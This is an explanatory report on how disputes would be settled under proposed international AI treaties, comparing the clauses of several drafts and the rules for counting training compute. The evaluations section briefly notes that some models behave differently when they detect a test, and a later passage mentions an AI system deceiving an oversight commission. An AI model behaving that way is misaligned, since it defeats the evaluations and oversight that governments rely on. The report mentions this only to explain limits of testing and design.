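# Dispute settlement and adjudication in proposed international AI agreements

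## What a treaty dispute is and who can decide it

Dispute settlement is any agreed way of ending a disagreement between the parties to a treaty, from diplomatic talks to a court judgment. An international agreement limiting AI development would need a way to settle disputes because its members would eventually disagree about what it required or whether one of them had complied. The strictest kind of settlement is adjudication, in which a third party applies the rules to the facts and makes a decision that binds both sides.

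Suppose states A and B have joined a treaty that caps any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. B estimates from electricity use and chip deliveries at a data centre in A that a company there used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on its newest model. A denies any breach. The company's records show 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the main run and 0.3 × 10²⁶ for a later phase, in which the company drilled the model on practice problems. A argues that the later phase is not "training" under the treaty. A also points out that the treaty lets a developer exceed the cap if it files an adequate safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), and that the company filed one as a precaution.

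How many operations the company used is a question of fact, which inspectors can in principle settle using logs and meters. Whether the later phase counts as training is a question of interpretation, which depends on the treaty's wording and purpose. The order in which a tribunal takes these questions matters, because the answer to the second can make it unnecessary to resolve the first in full. If the later phase counts, A's own figures total 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the cap, and the tribunal need not assess B's estimate unless the size of the excess matters. If the later phase does not count, the outcome depends on whose figures are right.

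Whether the safety case was good enough is a question of judgment. Two competent specialists could agree on every measurement in it and on the meaning of every article of the treaty, and still differ on whether the remaining risk is tolerable. But judgment and interpretation overlap, because "adequate" is a word in the treaty and lawyers can argue about its meaning. If the drafters write "adequate" without naming who decides, the question falls to whichever body turns out to have power over the dispute.

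B also needs a legal dispute before it can go to court, and a public accusation may not be enough to show one. In 1924 the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, defined a dispute as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact". The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* describes a case that failed on this requirement. The Marshall Islands had sued the United Kingdom for failing to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, relying partly on speeches at international conferences. In one of them, at Nayarit in Mexico in February 2014, its delegate accused the nuclear-armed states of failing in their legal obligations, but Britain did not attend that conference and the speech did not specify any British conduct. The Court held that a dispute exists only if, on the day the applicant files, the respondent knew or could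 not have failed to know that the applicant opposed its views. The judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote ended the case before any hearing on the merits. Vice-President Yusuf dissented, objecting that the awareness test was new and that the earlier judgments did not support it. B should therefore write to A before filing, and name the company, the run and the article. A treaty can remove the doubt by prescribing the form of such a notice.

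### Compute, thresholds and evaluations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, while 100,000 such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days. Drafters favor compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs a very large stock of chips and a great deal of power. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is only a proxy for danger, though, and as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models under the same cap. States can also disagree about which operations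 count, as A and B do.

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which stricter duties begin. A treaty might require tighter security once a model can guide someone with no training in biology through making a dangerous pathogen, or can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Such a threshold is based on the danger itself, and a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. But ability cannot be measured directly, and until someone defines "guide" and "unaided" in terms a tester can observe, two states can examine the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

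An evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers may give the model exam questions, set it a long task in a simulated computer network, or compare how far volunteers get with and without its help. The result depends on the model's tools, the number of attempts it gets and the testers' skill. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Evaluations would supply much of the evidence in the safety case that A's company filed, so a dispute over the safety case would quickly become a dispute over the tests.

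### The methods in Article 33

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter is the starting point for any dispute clause. When a dispute is likely to endanger international peace, it obliges the parties to seek a solution by peaceful means. It lists several, including negotiation, mediation, arbitration and judicial settlement, and lets the parties choose among them.

| Method | What happens | Does the outcome bind? |
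|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties talk to each other | Only if they conclude a binding agreement |
| Enquiry | A commission establishes the facts | Not unless the parties have agreed that it will |
| Mediation | An outsider helps the parties talk and proposes terms | No |
| Conciliation | A commission investigates and then proposes terms | No |
| Arbitration | Judges chosen for the one case decide it | Yes |
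| Judicial settlement | A standing court decides the case | Yes |

The article also mentions regional bodies and "other peaceful means". The latter phrase allows procedures that are important for AI, such as expert determination, which the article does not name. In expert determination, a specialist empowered by the treaty decides a technical question. The procedure is already established. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) has a heading for treaties that rely on expert panels to resolve technical disputes. The treaty determines whether the expert's answer is binding.

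Non-binding methods often settle disputes without a court. According to the United Nations handbook, negotiation settles most disputes, and treaties commonly require the parties to try it first. A mediator's proposals are not binding, but they can lead to a binding agreement. When the World Bank mediated between India and Pakistan over the waters of the Indus, the two sides first agreed, in 1952, to work out engineering measures that would increase the supply. They signed a treaty in 1960. That dispute had a large technical component, as an AI dispute would, but it took eight years to settle, which is a very long time in AI. Some treaties set time limits to prevent such delays. An inter-American treaty of 1936 gave the parties between three and six months to settle through a mediator, after which the dispute went to conciliation.

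A binding decision creates a legal duty to comply, but no police force enforces it. ICJ judgments are final and cannot be appealed. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay and four other governments wrote to encourage use of the Court, says that states usually make every effort to comply. If a state does not, the winner may turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called for compliance with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it. If the United States or China lost an AI dispute, the winner would probably get no help from the Council.

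### Consent and jurisdiction

International courts have jurisdiction, the power to hear a case, only over states that have consented to it, however strong the case against them. Consent can take several forms, and how useful a dispute clause is depends on which form it uses.

States can consent case by case. After a dispute arises, they can sign a special agreement that defines the question and sends it to a court or to arbitrators. A respondent may also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction after the other side has filed. Both routes work when both governments want an answer, but a government that expects to lose has little reason to agree.

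States can consent in advance, in the treaty itself, to have disputes decided by the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The seven governments' handbook offers a model clause that lets any party refer a dispute to the ICJ if it concerns the "interpretation or application" of the treaty and negotiation cannot settle it. Such a clause gives the ICJ compulsory jurisdiction, the power to hear a case without fresh consent from the state complained against. According to the handbook, about 40 per cent of the ICJ's cases up to 2014 were brought through treaties. The model clause for treaties with many parties allows a state to declare, on joining, that the clause does not bind it, but that state then cannot use the clause against the others.

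Or they can file a standing declaration with the UN that accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has done the same. The declaration can cover the interpretation of a treaty and "the existence of any fact" that would amount to a breach, so the Court could in principle rule on both what "training" means and how much compute A's company used. Questions of judgment are not a separate category, so the Court can decide them only where a treaty has turned them into a legal duty, such as a duty to file an adequate safety case.

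Declarations are a weak foundation for an AI treaty. States may attach reservations to them, and the seven governments supply standard wording for excluding a named treaty or a whole field. Reservations are reciprocal, so A could invoke B's reservation against B. More importantly, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have no declarations in force. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, put the number of states with declarations at 75 in March 2026. The United Nations' list shows the United States in brackets because it ended its declaration in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case. If A or B is one of these two powers, consent will have to come from the AI treaty itself or from an agreement made after the dispute has started.

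Many environmental treaties make conciliation compulsory but leave binding settlement optional. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) is an example. The parties must first negotiate, and may then jointly ask a third party to mediate. On joining, or at any time afterwards, a state may declare that it accepts arbitration, the ICJ or both as compulsory. If the two sides have not accepted the same procedure, either can demand a conciliation commission, unless they agree otherwise. Each side appoints an equal number of members, who jointly choose a chair. The commission then issues an award that the parties need only "consider in good faith".

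Under such a clause, B could force A to go through conciliation but not to accept the result. A might even stall the commission, since the article provides no way to appoint a chair if the members deadlock. The main difference from the ICJ model clause is that a state that joins a treaty with the model clause and stays silent has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, whereas a state that does the same under the ozone convention has accepted only conciliation. That makes the ozone formula easier to sign, but a treaty that borrows it may never allow a binding decision against the states that matter most.

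### International AI cooperation in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement between states sets limits on AI and provides for verifying them. The dispute between A and B and the cap it concerns are therefore both hypothetical.

The broadest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. According to the post, participants shared an interest in wider access to the technology, were split over human rights, and said very little in their statements about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly resolution that established it also created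 a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. Neither body has a mandate to decide whether a state has broken a rule.

China has promoted a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and intends to base in Shanghai. The Brookings Institution titled its briefing for a July 2026 dialogue *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

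After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House's statement, which describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. An incident channel helps two governments ask each other what has happened, but it gives nobody the power to rule on whether the answer is correct.

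Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the commitment as covering "any military decisions" in one clause and "major military actions" in the next. According to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Xinhua report doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If one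 government later accused the other of breaking it, they would first have to argue about what they had agreed, because there is no published text and no one with the role of interpreting the agreement.

Technical means of checking compliance are also unfinished. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that included both Chinese and Western scholars, examined in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries might turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that each could check. Their methods include oversight, technical proofs and checks built into computing infrastructure. They concluded that these vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides still need research and testing. If a treaty were concluded before that work is done, its tribunal would have to decide more questions of fact on poorer evidence.

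## What AI drafts and existing AI agreements say about disputes

Proposals for AI treaties cover in some detail how inspectors might track chips, but they cover much less thoroughly who would rule that a state had broken the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides such agreements into rules, technical mechanisms for checking compliance, and an institutional structure that enforces the rules, resolves disputes and penalizes violations. It examines only the technical mechanisms, and one of its sources alone lists up to a hundred policies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and discusses five processes that matter for putting an agreement into practice, from building scientific consensus to verification, but dispute settlement is not among them.

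Neither paper was designed to count dispute clauses, so the agreements and drafts themselves are better evidence. Seven are worth comparing. Governments have signed two of them, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The other five are proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a short draft treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of compute. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes regulating AI through a convention on human rights. Scholefield and colleagues end their review by recommending their own treaty.

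The last two are versions of one plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The website If Anyone Builds It published the first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany a 2025 book. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

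| Agreement or proposal | Dispute clause? | Who decides? | Binding? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | The disputing parties | Only if they agree on a binding method | No |
| WAICO agreement | Legal commentary mentions none | No known judge | Unknown | Unknown |
| Miotti | Yes | The disputing parties | Only if they agree on a binding method | No |
| If Anyone Builds It | Yes | A council of 15 governments | Partly | No |
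| Scher and colleagues | Yes | A council of two governments | Partly | No |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No | AI safety institutes judge models, but nobody judges states | Governments must pause a model that fails | No |
| Bajgar and Horenovsky | In outline | National courts, then an international agency | Yes, if states delegate the power | A hierarchy, but no appeal procedure |

Three of the five proposals contain a dispute clause, and two of those clauses let a council of governments rule against an unwilling state. In both cases, the accused state may have a seat on the council. Only Bajgar and Horenovsky give disputes to a specialized adjudication body, and they call their scheme exploratory. AI proposals therefore seldom name an adjudicator, in the sense of a third party whose decision binds both sides. The sample is small, and two of the five proposals are versions of the same plan.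 It probably also overstates how often AI proposals address disputes, because each of these five either contains treaty articles or describes a treaty's institutions.

### The two signed agreements

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. "Binding" refers here to the type of instrument, not its current effect. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

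Under Article 29, parties that disagree over how to interpret or apply the convention must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of the convention's members. The Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement but cannot impose one. The convention is unlikely to produce a dispute like the one between A and B because it sets no compute threshold. Its article on managing risk covers AI systems broadly rather than the capabilities of the most general models.

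Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Magliveras goes through its main articles and does not mention a dispute clause. He describes two organs, a Council of member states and a Secretariat, neither of which is a court. The organization's functions include matching supply and demand among members, building their AI capacity and aligning their technical standards. A member could neglect this work, but it would be hard to accuse one of cheating.

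Disputes would matter more if WAICO began to make binding rules, which Magliveras thinks it could do without a new treaty. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it might set up a panel to hear complaints. If the Council decided complaints itself, its ordinary voting rule would presumably apply. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 29 signatories became members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13.) But the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and with three members, a dispute between two of them would depend entirely on the third.

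### Proposals that leave the question open

Article XII of Miotti's draft requires parties that disagree about the treaty's interpretation or application to consult each other, with a view to settling the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. Those means could include arbitration or the ICJ, but both governments must agree on the method, and the article provides no time limit and no fallback if the talks fail. Since the Charter already covers disputes that threaten international peace, in practice the clause adds only a duty to talk about lesser ones, which a government could fulfil by attending every meeting without conceding anything.

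Miotti does require governments to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the American and Chinese vetoes would again apply. It also commits them to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would verify compliance. Those talks would determine whether the agency could make a compliance finding, a formal decision that a state has or has not kept its obligations.

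The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would rely on the judgment of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and evaluate the models above it. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that its developer paused. The treaty therefore specifies who decides whether a safety case is good enough, which many drafts do not.

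The proposed treaty has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between institutes, such as when A's institute clears the model and B's refuses to recognize the result. The review cites work by Marta Ziosi and others suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results. In early 2025, when the review came out, China had no official institute, only five institutions that between them did similar work. A treaty that relied on the institutes would first have to settle who would represent China.

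A body can also judge states' compliance without a dispute clause. In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation which, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, would certify that states comply with international standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Refusing to certify a state would therefore mean finding it non-compliant and restricting its trade with certified states, and a state that lost its certificate would want somewhere to appeal.

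The review describes two more plans that would need someone to settle disputes. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would create an international commission and a joint laboratory for models above a compute threshold. A framework convention from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would prohibit AI development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. The word "adequate" raises the same problem as in the safety case that A's company filed.

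Bajgar and Horenovsky come closest to proposing a court. Their convention would list rights that AI systems must not violate, such as the right to life and the protection of property. National courts would deal with companies. A case would go to the international level only if someone suspected that a state had breached the convention or failed to protect those rights. A specialized agency with its own monitors and adjudication body could then decide the case. It could also settle disputes between member states. They imagine a hierarchy of commissions in which a lower one could ask a higher one about a new principle, much as national courts in the EU refer questions to the European Court of Justice.

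The commissions could also revise their judgments later, when they had better AI tools and could see more of the consequences. Bajgar and Horenovsky want this power because an AI system would have less to gain from deceiving a commission that might discover the deception ten years later. In a dispute between states, the power would be a serious drawback, since a government that gave up a model or a data centre to comply with a ruling would want the ruling to be final. The scheme also excludes military AI. And because its test is harm to human rights, training above a compute cap would not in itself be a violation.

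### MIRI's Article XI, step by step

MIRI's draft has the most developed procedure of the five. Suppose A and B have joined it, and B believes A's company has exceeded the cap. B notifies A and shares its concern with the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and with the Director-General, who runs the technical staff. A must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The drafters adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halved the convention's ten-day limit for clarification because digital developments spread quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

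If A's answer does not resolve the issue, B may ask the Council to "assist in adjudicating and clarifying the concern". The Council passes on any relevant information it holds. It may have the technical staff compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. B may also request a challenge inspection, an inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Under Article X, B can request one as soon as it has credible information, without waiting for A's clarification. Once the Council calls for an inspection, A must grant access within 24 hours, though both A and B must approve the inspectors.

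If the Council finds that A broke the agreement, it can require further monitoring or restrictions on A's AI activities, or require A to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend that other parties take "Protective Actions", which range from seizing chips to cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The wording suggests that A must obey the requirements, but that sanctions and Protective Actions depend on whether other governments choose to act, so the table describes the decision as partly binding.

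Article XI leaves out much of what a lawyer for A would look for. It sets no deadline for the Council's decision and no standard of proof, and it gives A no right to a hearing, written reasons or an appeal. Scher and colleagues mention in their commentary that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to refer suitable cases to the ICJ, but they did not include that route in Article XI. Under the agreement's definitions, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to have been trying to create superintelligence, so B would not have to prove the developer's intent.

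### The accused member's vote

The Council begins with two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all its "proactive" decisions, and without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted". If a finding against a member counts as a proactive decision, that member can block it by voting no. Nothing in the articles on the Council, inspections, disputes or Protective Actions removes an accused member's vote.

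The draft does not define "proactive", and B could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive. The phrase "proposed changes" does fit a new policy better than a verdict. But B would still need A's vote to obtain a finding, because Article III contains no other voting rule and a majority of a two-member council is both members. The draft does not provide for removing A's vote or for letting one member decide alone. Article X expressly requires consensus for a challenge inspection, so A can veto one on its own territory.

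States outside the Council have no such protection, so the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, are the hardest to rule against. Together they could find that a third country had broken the agreement and order it to surrender hardware. That country would have no vote and could join the Council's deliberations only if invited.

Requiring both sides to agree works better before training starts. A declared training run above a certain size needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so it does not go ahead if either side refuses. If a state has hidden a run, however, disagreement between the two sides protects that state.

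An unresolved complaint between the two Council members could become dangerous. Article XII allows a state to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions are supposed to be a last resort, but the article does not require the Council to make a finding first. So after A blocked the finding, B could sabotage A's data centre based on its own evidence. The Council would then review whether B's action was necessary and proportionate, but B could use its vote to block a finding against itself. The parties also promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet the article's conditions. A would say that B's action did not meet them, and nobody would have the power to decide whether it did.

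In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical staff must give both of them everything it receives, so neither is expected to depend on the Council for reassurance. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The plan's weakness is that there may never be a ruling when one Council member accuses the other.

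### The version with fifteen members

The earlier draft on If Anyone Builds It has almost the same Article XI but a very different Council. Its 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the treaty's parties elect for two-year terms with a fair geographic spread. Each member has one vote, and the five permanent members have no veto. A majority, which is eight votes when all members are present, can approve a challenge inspection or find a violation. An accused member could therefore be outvoted even if it voted in its own favor.

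This Council can reach a decision in a dispute between the United States and China, which the later one may be unable to do. The decision may not be a good one, because the voters are governments with allies and trade to think about, and the draft does not require them to have any technical knowledge. The draft is also not entirely clear about who determines that a violation has occurred. Its article on training allows the treaty's agency to determine that a declared run violates the treaty, and then requires the agency to give all the parties enough information to determine whether a violation occurred. The draft doesn't explain what happens if the agency, the parties and the Council reach different conclusions. A separate conference of all the parties considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it, but has no stated power to overturn a finding.

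Scher and colleagues cut the Council from 15 members to two to make it more acceptable to the two leading powers, giving up some of its ability to decide cases. They explain that the smaller Council reflects geopolitical realities and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve each change. They also leave room for more members.

No voting rule can make a two-member council impartial in a dispute between its members. Taking away the accused member's vote would leave the accuser as the only judge, which neither Washington nor Beijing could accept. The same rule on a council of 15 would leave 14 governments to decide. If drafters want a ruling when there are only two members, they have to bring in someone else, such as additional Council members, a panel or a technical expert.

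### How common dispute clauses are

In a random sample of international agreements, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that about half had dispute resolution provisions (*If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?*, 2007). The AI proposals look ordinary by that standard, since three of the five have them.

But Koremenos also found that states include dispute provisions more often when cooperation is difficult, for example because members have strong incentives to cheat or face a lot of uncertainty. A cap on AI training would involve both, because a state that secretly exceeded it might gain a large advantage, and nobody knows exactly how much compute a dangerous model would need. One would therefore expect an AI treaty to have a dispute clause, and a draft without one is more unusual than the overall average suggests.

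Miotti's draft has a clause on disputes but no adjudicator. The lack of an adjudicator in MIRI's draft can be explained by its models, many of which come from arms control, where governments have generally made compliance decisions themselves.

### Reasons to leave adjudication out

The most important reason is that the United States and China would have to consent. An agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without them, and neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Insisting on a court might keep both countries out, and nobody could enforce its rulings against them anyway.

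States that object to a court could still consent to adjudication in part. They might accept a binding decision on how many operations a training run used and leave everything else to negotiation. Or they might make binding settlement optional, as in the ozone convention, and hope that governments accept it later. This is a better answer to their objection than pointing out that MIRI's draft already asks for something more intrusive than a court, because it would let a Chinese inspector stop an American training run. That comparison is only partly convincing because the inspectors' veto is mutual. Each government gains as much control over its rival as it gives up over its own industry, whereas a tribunal would take control away from both.

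Secrecy is a harder problem, because B's evidence might come from satellites, intercepted messages or a source inside A's company, and B might rather lose the case than reveal how it knows. A would also have secrets to protect, including its training code. The MIRI draft deals with this by relying heavily on each side's intelligence services. That may be enough to convince B, but it would be less useful for persuading a third country to join in sanctions, because that country would have to take B's word for what the evidence showed. A small panel with security clearances could examine the material in private and publish only its conclusion. Article XI already allows closed technical sessions, so the draft has some precedent for this.

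Courts are also slow. A developer with enough chips could exceed the cap within two weeks, long before a tribunal could hear the case. That is a good reason to give someone the power to order a temporary halt, but a tribunal can still rule afterwards. A council that has no deadline and needs the accused state's agreement may be no faster than a court.

Precise rules can prevent some disputes. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps avoid arguments over vague wording. Their definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, so A could not claim that drilling a model on practice problems was not training. But the definition cannot establish how many operations the company actually used. The draft also restricts certain kinds of AI research, where the boundaries are much less sharp than a number. A division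 of the technical staff, with a representative from each party, would clarify which research the agreement restricts, although either Council member could veto its decisions.

Finally, these are early drafts. If Anyone Builds It presents its treaty as an illustration and says its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. It is reasonable to work out what a treaty should prohibit before designing a court for it. Some lawyers would still start on the institutions early. According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favor a framework convention on AI, which would set general duties and leave the details to later agreements, but they advise specifying verification and implementation mechanisms at the outset.

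The amendment rules are a strong argument for including an independent judge in the first text. Under MIRI's agreement, an amendment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block it. Under the earlier version, any party can block an amendment by objecting. If the first text has no independent judge, a government that has a veto and expects to be accused can prevent the others from adding one.

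## Deciding whether a model crossed a threshold

Governments can agree on a numerical limit and still dispute whether someone has exceeded it. Scher and colleagues expect their limit to prevent disputes, but the first precedent they cite is the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The two governments argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the cap because they disagreed about the measurements. With training compute, governments could also disagree about what to measure.

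### Calculating the compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should count compute under the EU's AI Act, use this formula:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform each second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip achieves on average, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

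The main limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Suppose a company in state A trains a model for 14 days on 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.45 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent utilization, the total is about 9.8 × 10²³, just under the limit, and at 45 percent it is about 1.10 × 10²⁴, which is over. The run reaches the limit at 40.8 percent, so an error of one percentage point in the utilization estimate could change the verdict.

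State B might learn the number of chips from delivery records and the dates from power use, but it would probably need the company's logs to establish utilization. The Commission had the same difficulty when it estimated the compute used for some published models. One developer had reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilization and calculated about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but at 40 percent the same hours give 5.3 × 10²³.

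A company and an inspector can also honestly report different utilization for the same run. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The Commission lets companies leave out the repeated calculations, but Scher and colleagues define FLOP as a measure "based on the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include them. The company might therefore report 40 percent while an inspector reading the chips' counters reports 45.

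A second method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 20 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion training tokens would need about 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could compare that with the hardware figure, and a large gap would suggest that somebody had left something out. But this method also depends on the developer's records, and the Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

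The European Commission accepts any method if the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. With a 10²⁴ FLOP limit and the same tolerance, any reported figure between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁴ would be consistent with a true figure on either side of the limit. That margin is tolerable in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings extra duties, but far too loose for a prohibition. A treaty with a hard cap needs either much more accurate measurement or a lower threshold at which inspectors start monitoring, such as the 10²² FLOP threshold that Scher and colleagues use.

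### What counts as training

Suppose the logs show that utilization was 40 percent, but also that the same chips spent two days before the run generating training data. An older model wrote practice problems and solutions for the new one to learn from. At 40 percent utilization, this adds 1.4 × 10²³ operations and brings the total to about 1.12 × 10²⁴. Whether A has broken the limit now depends on whether producing this "synthetic data" counts as part of training.

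Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Running the older model doesn't change any model's parameters, so A has the better argument from the text. B could reply that the definition includes "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from material it generated, and that generating the data was a step in the same process. B would win under the European Commission's approach, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

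The Commission doesn't require companies to count failed data-generation experiments if they discard the results. If A's company threw away the first day's data, it could call that day a failed experiment, while B would call it ordinary selection. The exception for public data could also cause problems in a treaty, since a company might publish its synthetic data to remove it from the total.

The two texts differ on several other points.

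| Point in dispute | Scher and colleagues' definitions | European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher | Every operation counts equally |
| Synthetic data | No express rule | Counts unless the data is public |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, except for training a separate model to grade answers |
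| Distillation | No rule on the larger model's compute | The larger model's training does not count |
| Merged models | No rule | The training of every merged model counts |
| Further training | A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP | Added to the total if the original developer does it |

Number format matters because chips work faster when they store numbers less precisely. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If A's company trained in 8-bit at 40 percent of the 8-bit speed, its total would be about 1.96 × 10²⁴, far over the limit under either text. If B knew the chips, the dates and the utilization but not the number format, its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

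The two texts give different FLOP counts for operations on 32-bit numbers. A run of 6 × 10²³ such operations counts as 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the Commission, but presumably as 1.2 × 10²⁴ under Scher and colleagues' rule. The second figure is uncertain because their definition of FLOP does not explain how to convert one number format into another. A tribunal could convert by the number of bits or by how long the same chip would take with each format, and on some hardware the results would differ.

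Reinforcement learning is clearer because the draft names it. A might compare the model's practice attempts, which can use much of the compute, to synthetic data. But they probably count, because the model cannot learn from rewards without making them. Drafters should not assume that everyone shares this view, since Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree over whether a threshold should cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase, or also later training and even the compute used to run the finished model.

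Distillation and merging could let a developer produce a stronger model without a large new run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A company that owned a model trained on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the treaty could pass on some of its abilities to a new model for a fraction of the compute. Scher and colleagues partly address this by limiting runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and the technical staff could leave distillation off it. Merging means combining the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. If each of two models took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, the Commission would assign the merged model 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft treaty, A could argue that neither run exceeded the limit and that averaging parameters is not training.

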